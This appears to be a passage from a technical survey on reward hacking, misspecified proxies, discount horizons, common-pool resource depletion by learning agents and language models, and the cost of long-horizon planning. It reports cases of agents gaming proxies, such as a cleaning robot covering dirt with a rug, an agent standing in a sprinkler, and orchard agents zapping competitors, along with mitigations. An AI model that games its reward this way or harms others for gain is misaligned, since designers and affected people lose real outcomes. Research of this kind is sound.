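Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies are safe to optimise, whatever path the optimisation takes. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

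$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from π′ to π then improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because whenever it ranks cleaning one set of rooms above cleaning another, the higher-ranked option is worth at least as much to the owner.

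But that proxy is safe only if the robot never acts at random. For example, one robot might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and flips a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. The proxy gives them 1 and 0.5, but their true values are 1 and 1.5.

The main theorem generalises this. If an agent can use any policy, including random ones, and the true reward does not score all policies equally, an unhackable proxy must either rank policies exactly as the true reward does or score them all equally, which makes it useless. Potential-based shaping, described earlier, keeps the ranking, but leaving out or simplifying part of what the designer wants usually changes it.

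The proof is easiest to follow for an agent that flips a weighted coin at the start and then follows either the best policy or the worst one. Suppose two unhackable rewards share the same best and worst policies. For any other policy, some weighting of the coin gives the same true return, and some weighting gives the same proxy return. If matching the true return takes a 40% chance of following the best policy and matching the proxy return takes a 60% chance, a coin with a 50% chance does better than the other policy on the true reward and worse on the proxy, so the rewards would be hackable. The two weightings must therefore be equal for every policy, which means that the rewards rank all policies the same way.

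The result still holds for only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. With a finite set of policies, however, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to restrict the available policies, limit optimisation or use methods that don't optimise a reward.

They also say that their definition may be too strict, because it includes policies with a low proxy score and a high true one, which an agent is unlikely to come across. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change by accident. A hackable proxy is one that could go wrong, and the theorem doesn't establish how often or how badly it will.

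### What the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy must eventually do harm. In its model, the world has attributes that people value, and the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so an agent can't keep raising every attribute.

In their example, the designers of a content-ranking system care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the values start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18. Optimising the two rewarded attributes may first bring all four to 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. If optimisation continues, the values end at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0 (assuming that none can go below zero), and the total drops to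 14.1. A weak optimiser might stop near the peak that a stronger one goes past. This example fits the gradual declines in the simulators but doesn't explain the jumps.

The possible harm depends on how far the neglected attributes can fall. By the main theorem, optimisation eventually pushes the total below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one attribute outside the proxy must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for instance, when each attribute brings diminishing benefit for the resources it uses, and both the benefits and the resource use add up across attributes.

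Suppose two attributes x and y always sum to 0 and have a combined value of (1 − e⁻ˣ) + (1 − e⁻ʸ), but the proxy rewards only x. Raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the combined value from 0 to −1.1, and raising it to 5 lowers it to −146. Each increase in x takes resources from y, and the loss from y grows much faster than the gain from x.

One remedy in the model is for the agent to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy values the other attributes correctly. But the agent would have to protect a large set of things that nobody has listed.

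Alternatively, people can keep changing the proxy. At each update they include the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources each one uses, and they update the proxy again before the agent has gone too far. This guarantees improvement if people know which attributes those are and the agent wastes no resources, moves slowly compared with the updates and doesn't stop people from changing its objective. Updating limits how long each proxy stays in use but doesn't shorten the agent's planning horizon. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible outcome but requires the assumptions of both.

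### Staying close to a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by comparing them with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized network that people had checked. For the average-speed proxy, the trusted network had a single hidden layer of four units. The three detectors measured how differently the two policies would act in the same situations, and each did poorly on at least one task. On the epidemic task, one detector ranked a harmful policy as more suspicious than a harmless one 88% of the time, but another did so only 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

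A trusted policy can also serve as a constraint during training. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a reward whose correlation with the true reward, r, is above zero in the situations a trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the trusted policy gets. In the traffic simulator, the trusted policy is a standard model of human driving, under which high average speed goes with short commutes. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for these rewards because they measured it on policies from their own training runs. The correlation therefore depends on the policy as well as the proxy.

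The theorem gives a lower bound on the true improvement of a policy π over the trusted policy π₀:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here R is the true reward, R̃ is the proxy, and each σ is a standard deviation under the trusted policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy improves the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the true reward improves by at least 0.19 standard deviations. Above a χ² of about 2.8, the bound is negative, so it no longer guarantees that the true reward improves.

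Chi-squared divergence rises steeply when a policy often enters situations that are rare under the trusted policy. If it spends 10% of its time in a situation where the trusted policy spends 0.1%, χ² is about 9.8. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which chatbot developers commonly use for this purpose, is about 0.37.

Penalising a policy for reaching different states from a trusted policy works better than penalising it for choosing different actions, because small differences between actions can add up over a long horizon. An insulin policy makes 288 decisions a day. If it gives slightly less insulin than the trusted policy each time, each decision is almost the same, but together they can push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The two penalties are equivalent if only one step counts (γ = 0).

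Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in Pan and colleagues' simulators and in a gridworld by Leike and colleagues. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. In the insulin simulator, they reversed the earlier roles, making health the true objective and cost the proxy. The table gives the true reward for each policy, using the chi-squared version of each penalty.

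| Simulator | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone made the traffic result 25 times worse than human-like driving. In the traffic and insulin simulators, adding the penalty for departing from the trusted policy's situations and actions closed about 85% of the gap between the trusted policy and training on the true reward. In the epidemic simulator, it closed only 11%. The epidemic proxy leaves out political cost, and staying near a trusted policy can prevent a disaster but doesn't give the agent the information missing from the proxy.

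The method requires a reasonably good trusted policy and an estimate of r, which is hard to get without knowing the true reward. The results in the table also somewhat overstate the method's performance, because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer outside the laboratory couldn't identify.

### Preparing for the worst case

The true reward could be any of the many functions that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. For a given policy, they can calculate that worst reward exactly. With the proxy rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the trusted policy, and with P as the new policy's average proxy reward, the guaranteed improvement in standard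 deviations is

$$rP-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-P^2}$$

In the example above, this guarantees an improvement of 0.20 instead of 0.19. Both bounds reach zero at the same χ², so they certify the same policies as no worse than the trusted one. They differ in how much improvement they guarantee, and therefore in which policy training favors.

Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method estimates χ² with a second neural network that had been trained too little to detect some situations the trusted policy never visits. Training that network for longer improved the worst-case results even without the new objective.

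The new method had better worst-case returns than the old one and competitive true rewards. The worst-case comparison favours the new method because it optimises worst-case returns. A fairer test used 1,000 possible true rewards sampled at each of several correlation levels. At most levels in the traffic and epidemic simulators, the new method's results were higher on average and varied less.

Designers still have to choose r. Liu and colleagues chose the value with the best worst-case return, which they could do without knowing the true reward. This was 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the epidemic and 0.9 for insulin. They acknowledge having no principled way to find the best value. A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. It shows which features an agent could exploit, but its advantage shrinks when the true reward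 depends on a feature that the designers didn't list.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, describes a method that doesn't require a trusted policy. It reduces a reward wherever several value estimates, or several annotators, disagree about it. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, using simulated annotators. The method assumes that errors in the reward are small wherever there is little disagreement. Average speed on a highway could break that assumption, since everyone can agree on its value even when it is the wrong thing to measure.

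### A gap of known size

In most simulators, the difference between proxy and true reward is hard to trace to particular actions. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, preprint, October 2026) uses an environment where that difference can be counted exactly. A robot moves on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, while the true reward counts the units of dirt that reach the bin. The robot can raise the sensor's count without delivering any dirt, either by covering the dirt with a rug or by picking it up and keeping it.

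The robot trained on the sensor's count ended with a sensor score of 23 and a true score of 0. Osei then subtracted 2 from the reward each time the robot covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. The robot trained on this new reward also ended with a sensor score of 23, but it delivered two of the four units of dirt and covered none.

Because the robot can carry only one unit at a time, the increase in the sensor score always equals the number of deliveries plus the cost. If a rule kept the cost at or below K, the number of deliveries would be at least the increase in the sensor score minus K in every episode. Osei proves this but didn't train a robot with such a rule. The guarantee also depends on knowing both exploits in advance and on each unit of dirt counting towards only one outcome.

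The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which the first robot never saw. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot slipped back towards its old behaviour despite the penalty. Some figures also conflict. The sensor score rose by 2 for one robot and 3 for the other, yet the paper gives both a final score of 23 on the same layout.

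The second robot must have ended its final run still carrying dirt, because the run has a cost of 1 and no covered dirt, although Osei describes the robot as free of both exploits. Osei attributes the missed deliveries to inefficient movement near the edges of the grid. The short horizon may also have contributed. Picking up dirt earns 1 immediately, while the penalty of 2 for not delivering it arrives only at the end of the 40-step episode. At Osei's γ of 0.95, a penalty 40 steps away counts for only 0.26, so the robot still gains by picking up dirt and keeping it. At γ = 0.99, the penalty would count for 1.34, which is more than the reward. A longer horizon would make this penalty more effective, whereas in the traffic example it makes the agent block the ramp.

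## The fishery and the two-step planner: harm from a short horizon alone

In the boat race and the traffic simulator, the reward was wrong, and the horizon affected only whether and how the error showed. A short horizon can also do harm when the reward is right. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which an agent with a correct reward function never earns any reward because of how it looks ahead.

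### A reward that is always better tomorrow

At each step the agent can go right, which earns nothing, or go up, which earns a single reward and ends its chances of earning any more. Going up at step n earns n/(n+1), so the reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and so on. The agent adds up only the rewards for the present step and the next one, and it makes a new plan at every step.

At step 1, going up earns 1/2, while going right and then up earns 2/3. The agent therefore goes right, planning to go up at step 2. But at step 2 its plan extends to step 3, where going up earns 3/4, so it goes right again. The next reward is always slightly larger, so the agent always postpones going up and earns 0, the worst possible result in this environment.

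An agent that discounts by a factor γ per step behaves differently. It waits at step n only if the next reward is still larger after discounting:

$$\gamma\,\frac{n+1}{n+2} > \frac{n}{n+1}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad n+1 < \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}$$

The left side of the second inequality grows with every step, so the agent eventually stops waiting. The agent goes up at step 3 and earns 0.75 when γ = 0.9, but goes up at step 31 and earns 0.97 when γ = 0.999.

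The two-step planner postpones forever because the largest reward within its horizon is always the last one. An agent that looks exactly three steps ahead, or exactly a hundred, does the same. At γ = 0.5, the discounting agent also has a horizon of roughly two steps, but it goes up immediately and earns 1/2, as does an agent that counts only the present step. Lengthening a fixed horizon from one step to two therefore turns a mediocre result into the worst one, and lengthening it further doesn't help.

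Either of two small changes does help. If the agent counts every reward up to a fixed date, such as step 10, it waits until then and earns 10/11. Or it can keep its two-step horizon but discount the second step by γ = 0.9. It then goes up at step 3, as it would with an infinite horizon and the same γ.

### Time inconsistency

The two-step planner is time-inconsistent, which means that it abandons its earlier plans even though it has learned nothing new. Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly when an agent avoids this. Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that the agent, at time k, gives to a reward at time t. Its plans are consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a constant $\alpha_k$ such that

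$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad\text{for all } t \ge k$$

To pass the test, an agent must keep the relative weights of any two future rewards the same as it gets closer to them. The two-step planner fails because at step 1 it gives the rewards at steps 2 and 3 weights of 1 and 0, but at step 2 it gives both a weight of 1. An agent with a fixed final date passes because its weights never change.

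If the weights depend only on the delay, discounting by a constant factor is the only method that is consistent over time. Suppose an agent gives weights of w₀, w₁ and w₂ to rewards now, one step away and two steps away. One step later, the rewards that had weights w₁ and w₂ will have weights w₀ and w₁. Their ratio stays the same only if w₂/w₁ = w₁/w₀. The same argument applies to longer delays, so each extra step has to multiply the weight by the same factor γ.

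People often break this rule. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the time comes they take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Economists often model this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + κ × delay. With κ = 0.2 per day, the $110 is initially worth $15.28 and the $100 is worth $14.29, so the person prefers the $110. Thirty days later, the $110 is worth $91.67, so the person takes the $100.

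An agent that knows it will replan can do better. Suppose the two-step planner expects to go up at even-numbered steps only. At step 2, it knows that it would go right at step 3, and it can't see step 4, so it goes up. At step 1, it foresees this, so it goes right and earns 2/3. But going up at odd-numbered steps only is just as stable and earns 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter consider this ambiguity another reason to use consistent discounting.

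Game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, as the two-step planner does. Lattimore and Hutter think these programs rarely fail seriously, presumably because few games have rewards like those in their example. They also prove that an agent loses little when its weights are nearly consistent, so an engineer can safely cut off ordinary discounting after enough steps.

### A planner that empties the lake

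Discounting by a constant factor prevents endless postponement, but it can lead a planner to use up a resource that would have lasted forever. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that a fishery's sole owner may maximise profit by fishing the stock to extinction.

Let x be the stock left after fishing, as a share of the most the water can support. In a simple version of the problem, the stock grows by rx(1 − x) before the next harvest, every ton caught earns the same amount, and fishing costs nothing. Leaving one more ton in the water costs the planner one ton now. At the next step, the planner can catch that ton plus the growth it has added. The planner therefore leaves fish until the discounted gain just equals the cost, which happens when marginal growth equals 1/γ − 1:

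$$r(1-2x) = \frac{1}{\gamma} - 1, \qquad x = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1/\gamma - 1}{r}\right)$$

If the formula gives a negative x, the planner catches everything. For r = 0.05, the results are:

| Discount factor | Approximate horizon | Stock left | Steady catch per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 0% | 0% |
| 0.96 | 25 steps | 8% | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 40% | 1.2% |
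| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 49% | 1.25% |

The fish survive only if γ is above 1/(1 + r), or about 0.952, which corresponds to a horizon of 21 steps. Doubling the horizon from 10 steps to 20 would therefore not save them, but extending it to 25 would save a small stock.

Suppose the lake starts full. At γ = 0.99, the planner catches 60% of capacity immediately and 1.2% at each later step. At γ = 0.9, it catches 100% immediately and nothing afterwards. By 34 steps after the first catch, the planner with γ = 0.99 has caught more in total.

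The impatient planner still makes no mistake by its own objective. At γ = 0.9, catching everything is worth 1 and the patient plan is worth 0.71. At γ = 0.99, catching everything is still worth 1, but the patient plan is worth 1.79.

The sharp threshold depends on every ton being worth the same. Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, studied benefits that don't rise in proportion to the catch. In their model, an interest rate above the species' growth potential makes extinction the best plan only if the initial stock is small.

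### A short horizon or a wrong objective?

A discount factor of 0.9 equals an interest rate of 11% per step. An owner who can earn 11% elsewhere gets richer by selling all the fish and investing the money, so γ = 0.9 is correct for this owner. People who want to eat fish from the lake in fifty years would call the owner's objective wrong.

Now suppose an engineer wants the largest total catch over a long period but sets γ to 0.9 because training is unstable at 0.99. The lake ends up just as empty, but in this case we would naturally say the horizon was too short. The planner behaves identically in both cases and only what people wanted differs, so whether a low γ is a short horizon or a wrong objective is partly a matter of description. The same question arises for a recommender system that counts only immediate clicks. Some developers also choose a short horizon deliberately, as a safety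 measure.

Distinguishing the two errors is still useful because they have different remedies. If each step's reward is right and only the weights on later steps are wrong, raising γ solves the problem. But in the traffic simulator, where the reward was average speed, raising γ could make the agent block the ramp.

The two-step planner is a clearer case of a planning error because, even by its own two-step measure, going up would be worth more at every step than the zero it actually gets.

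### Impatience and the cost to others

Clark's planner owns the whole fishery. When several agents share one, they can empty it even if all of them are patient, because each keeps all of its own catch but bears only part of the loss from depleting the stock. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons.

The GovSim simulation, from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), makes the two causes easy to compare. Five fishers share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave doubles at the end of each month, up to that limit. They can sustain a catch of at most 50 tons a month, or 10 each.

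Each ton left in this lake (up to 50) becomes two, so a sole owner would leave 50 tons whenever γ is above 0.5, which requires little patience. But suppose one of the five fishers leaves an extra ton, and next month the group catches everything and divides it equally. That fisher gives up one ton now and gets back two fifths of a ton later, which isn't worthwhile at any γ.

The answer changes if the other four take exactly 10 tons each whatever happens. The fifth can then take the remaining 60 tons once, or take 10 every month. Ten tons a month is worth 10/(1 − γ), which is more than 60 if γ is above about 0.83. A longer horizon can therefore lead a selfish agent to conserve the lake, but only if it can rely on the others to limit their catch.

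### Learning agents in an orchard

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues trained agents to collect apples on a grid. An empty spot has a 10% chance per step of regrowing its apple if more than four apples remain nearby, a 1% chance if one or two remain, and no chance if none do. If agents strip a patch completely, it stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps.

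A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. The team then trained twelve agents together on a larger map, each learning only from the apples it collected. For about 900 games, the agents were clumsy and apples remained plentiful. As they got better at finding apples, they began to strip the map. At the worst point, they ate every apple by about halfway through each game and collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random.

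The default discount factor was 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 100 steps. An agent that bore all the losses from its own harvesting learned restraint, so the main cause of the depletion was that each agent's harvesting also hurt others, not that the agents were impatient. The two experiments used different maps, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, a longer horizon would not have given any of the twelve agents a reason to leave apples for the other eleven.

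The group later recovered without the agents learning restraint. Each agent could fire a beam that removed another from the game for 25 steps. After about 1,500 games, agents increasingly used it on their competitors, so fewer agents were harvesting at any time. The total harvest rose slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

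In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. It drove the others out of part of the map and harvested sustainably there, while they generally depleted the rest of the map. It collected more apples than they did. This agent was in much the same position as Clark's owner, because the apples it left in its territory would still be there for it later. But on maps with walled areas that were easy to defend, the apples were also divided more unequally.

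### The same lake at the same discount factor

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) separated the two causes more cleanly by training simple learning programs on the GovSim lake, all with γ = 0.9. The Kant-Q method learns which catch would be best if every agent chose the same one. In a second method, each agent learns from its own catch alone, and in a third, from the group's average catch. The table gives the results for five agents over twelve months.

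| What each agent learns from | Average request from a full lake | Months fished | Total catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its catch when all choose alike (Kant-Q) | 10 tons | 12 | 120 tons |
| Its own catch | 48 tons | 1 | 20 tons |
| The group's average catch | 9 tons | 12 | 113 tons |

A discount factor of 0.9 was high enough to conserve the lake, so discounting can't explain why the independent learners emptied it in the first month. They asked for nearly five times the sustainable amount because their method did not account for how the group's combined catch would affect the lake.

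The independent learners' training may also have contributed. They made random requests half the time, averaging about 21 tons each, so one agent's restraint would rarely have saved the lake. The agents that learned from the group's catch explored much less in the run shown here. When they explored as much as the independent learners, they kept the lake alive but caught only 2 tons each all year.

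Kant-Q got the same result with 200 agents, but it used shared exploration, in which all agents try the same random action at the same time. When agents explored separately, even a group of five fished out the lake after 5.4 months on average. The method also assumes that every agent uses it, and an agent that doesn't can exploit the rest.

### Language models around the lake

Piatti and colleagues built GovSim to test language models, with five copies of one model playing the fishers. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. Two other scenarios, a shared pasture and a river polluted by factories, use the same arithmetic. A run counts as survival if the resource lasts twelve months.

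GPT-4o survived in 53.3% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 6.7%. The other eight models in the main comparison never survived, and most used up the resource in the first month. All of these models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

This experiment had no discount factor. Each fisher's instructions were to optimise his own income "in the long run over many months", which requires patience but also self-interest. A model might empty the lake in the first month because it gives little weight to later income, because it predicts that the others will overfish, or because it fails to optimise, having not worked out the consequences.

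Piatti and colleagues favour the last explanation. When they asked models to choose a catch without any group interaction, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also survived longer in the simulation, but stronger models might do better at both for other reasons.

The team also added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. This lengthened survival by an average of four months. The sentence draws the agents' attention to the future, spares them from calculating the sustainable catch and gives them a number to agree on, so we can't tell from the improvement which of these the models had lacked. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses GovSim to test coordination methods, omits the hint because it would supply the reasoning that those methods should produce.

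The outcome also depended on the group. When the agents couldn't talk to each other, the four most successful models overused the resource 22% more. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. Neither change shortened the period over which the agents were supposed to plan.

Some later experiments vary the group's institutions. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) adds leaders, while *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to take everything that remains. These changes mainly affect how agents deal with one another's interests.

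### Newer models that act as if impatient

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for impatience in language models. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 played households sharing an energy reserve that renews itself. Each had instructions to keep its own electricity running. They couldn't communicate or see how much the others had taken.

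All three models preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its maximum rate of renewal, and ran it down when demand was 10% or 20% higher. In the 20% case, the reserve took five to seven rounds to fall below the level at which it renews fastest. The same agents then had to rely more on fallback energy, and the reserve lost capacity.

To find out whether self-interest alone could explain this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what four purely self-interested optimisers would do. The optimisers sustained the reserve at a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a horizon of about 20 rounds, but at lower discount factors they depleted it much as the language models did. The paper concludes that the models behaved like "impatient optimisers".

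This result differs from the one in the orchard, where agents with a long horizon depleted the resource because they ignored the harm to others. In the energy reserve, self-interested agents should have conserved the resource if they were patient enough, so lengthening their horizon might help.

But the agents in the calculation understand how the reserve works and anticipate one another correctly. Language models that overestimated how fast the reserve renews, or expected the others to drain it, could produce the same decline without being impatient. A more direct test would change only how far ahead the agents plan. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes a 2025 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues that comes closer. Agents that explicitly considered future consequences conserved a shared resource better than agents that decided myopically.

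## Montezuma's Revenge: the cost of optimising a distant goal

Designers could avoid many of the failures described so far by rewarding only the final outcome and giving the system a very long horizon. They rarely do, because a system trained this way may never come across the reward, and because long horizons take more computation and make learning less reliable. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the best-known example of the first problem, rewards are too rare to learn from.

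In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a pyramid full of traps. The player earns the first 100 points by picking up a key in the opening room. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, get past a rolling skull and climb another ladder, and a mistake usually means losing a life. A learning program that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never reaches the key.

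DeepMind's deep Q-network, which in 2015 learned to play many Atari games about as well as a professional game tester, scored 0 on this one. Human testers scored between 4,000 and 5,000. Later programs did much better because they searched differently:

| Year | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Deep Q-network | 0 |
| 2016 | Bonus reward for rarely seen screens | Over 3,000 |
| 2018 | Bonus reward for screens that a neural network finds unfamiliar | About 8,000 |
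| 2019 | Go-Explore, without knowledge of the game | About 43,000 |
| 2019 | Go-Explore, with some knowledge of the game | Over 650,000 |

These scores are out of date, and the game no longer tests the limits of the best systems, but it still shows why designers add intermediate rewards.

### A lock with twenty choices

Suppose a lock opens only after twenty correct choices in a row, each between left and right. Someone who chooses at random opens it about once in a million (2²⁰) tries. At a thousand tries per second, that takes about 17 minutes on average. With fifty choices, it would take more than 30,000 years.

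A longer horizon doesn't help here. At γ = 0.99, a reward twenty steps away still counts for about 80% of its full value, so discounting doesn't stop the agent from learning to open the lock. But until it has opened the lock once, it has no evidence that any sequence of choices is better than another. In the terms used earlier, this is a failure to optimise rather than a problem with the reward or the horizon.

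Now suppose the designer gives a small reward for each correct choice, and a wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. Each failed try then reveals at least one more correct choice, so an agent that remembers them opens the lock within 21 tries. This speed makes intermediate rewards attractive to designers, even though they can lead to behaviour like that of the agent that stayed on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge. Potential-based shaping avoids that danger, but the designer still has to know roughly which states are promising.

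An exploration bonus requires less knowledge. A common form is β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s and β sets the size of the bonus. If the agent can see how many choices it has got right so far, each new position earns a bonus, which keeps the agent moving forward. The bonus shrinks with every visit, so the agent can't rely on one state for reward as the boat did with its lagoon. But the bonus is still a proxy. An agent rewarded for novelty may keep watching a screen of random static because the static always looks new.

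Go-Explore keeps a list of the situations it has reached, restores the game to one of them and explores from there, so it doesn't need a bonus to draw the agent back to a promising place. In the lock, it can resume after the tenth correct choice without repeating the first ten. The 2019 program could do this because a game emulator can save and reload its state, which is impossible with a hospital patient or a road.

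All of these methods depend on some sign of progress. If the lock gave no sign until the twentieth choice, even a systematic search would take about half a million tries on average.

### The cost of looking ahead

Finding the reward is only part of the cost. A planner that already knows every rule of its environment also has to work out what its actions will lead to many steps later. The standard method is value iteration. Let $v_n(s)$ be the most reward the planner can expect from state s over n steps, with $v_0(s) = 0$. Then

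$$v_n(s) = \max_a \left\{ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{n-1}(s') \right\}$$

where R is the reward and P the probability of moving to state s′. Applying this formula once to every state is called a sweep, and each sweep looks one step further ahead. It also multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so cutting the error a hundredfold takes the smallest n for which γⁿ is no more than 0.01.

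| Discount factor | Approximate horizon | Sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 4,603 |

The number of sweeps grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a sweep takes at most 10 million multiplications, so an ordinary computer can run even 4,603 sweeps. The number of states is usually the bigger obstacle. The Atari console has 128 bytes of working memory, which allows up to 2¹⁰²⁴ states, or about 10³⁰⁸, too many for any computer to sweep through.

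Theoretical results about how much computation planning requires can seem to contradict one another because researchers define the input differently. In 1987, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied planners that receive a complete list of the states, actions, probabilities and rewards. They showed that the problem is P-complete if the horizon is at most polynomial in the length of that list. A computer can solve it in polynomial time, but it is among the hardest problems of that kind, so using many processors in parallel probably won't speed it up dramatically.

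*On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) settled the remaining case, where the horizon can be much longer than the list. The input is again the full list, plus the horizon H written in binary. Deciding whether a given action is the best first move is then EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the input.

The number of sweeps grows only in proportion to the horizon H, so each extra step of horizon doesn't double the work. The number doubles with each extra binary digit needed to write H down. A horizon of one million takes 20 digits, for example, and a horizon of two million takes 21. The theorem rules out a general shortcut that would let planners skip most of the sweeps. Balaji and colleagues show that the best policies are very unlikely to always have a simple structure that planners could exploit.

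The computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the horizon if the planner can't list the states. Kearns, Mansour and Ng proposed a planner for this case in 1999. It uses a simulator that returns a random next state and reward for any state and action. From the current state, the planner tries each action several times, then does the same from every state it reaches, and so on until it reaches the horizon. With two actions and five tries of each, looking ten steps ahead takes about ten billion calls to the simulator, and looking eleven steps ahead takes about ten times as many.

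The amount of computation this method needs doesn't depend on the number of states, so in principle it works for environments as large as an Atari game. Kearns and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, computation must grow exponentially with the horizon for any planner that has only a simulator. As with the lock, if the only reward lies at the end of one of 2ᴴ paths and nothing along the way marks the right one, a planner has to search a large share of them.

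### Long horizons need surprisingly little extra data

A learner that doesn't know the rules has to gather experience. In environments with a limited number of states and actions, the amount it needs can grow more slowly than polynomially with the horizon, contrary to what Jiang and Agarwal conjectured in 2018. Wang, Du and colleagues proved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020).

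In their setting, the learner plays episodes of H steps in an unknown MDP with S states and A actions. Rewards are never negative and total at most 1 per episode. The learner has to find a policy whose expected total is within ε of the best. Their bound on the number of episodes their method needs grows with H no faster than log³H, so lengthening the horizon from a thousand steps to a million multiplies the bound by about eight.

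The method starts from a long list of candidate policies that is certain to include a nearly optimal one. Trying each policy separately would take too many episodes, so the learner reuses its experience. Whenever a policy takes an action in a state, the learner records what happened, and it can later use that record to simulate other policies that take the same action there. It plays a new episode only when its records are likely to run out during a simulation. The number of episodes therefore grows with the logarithm of the list's length. The computation grows faster than that, because the learner still has to evaluate every policy on the enormous list.

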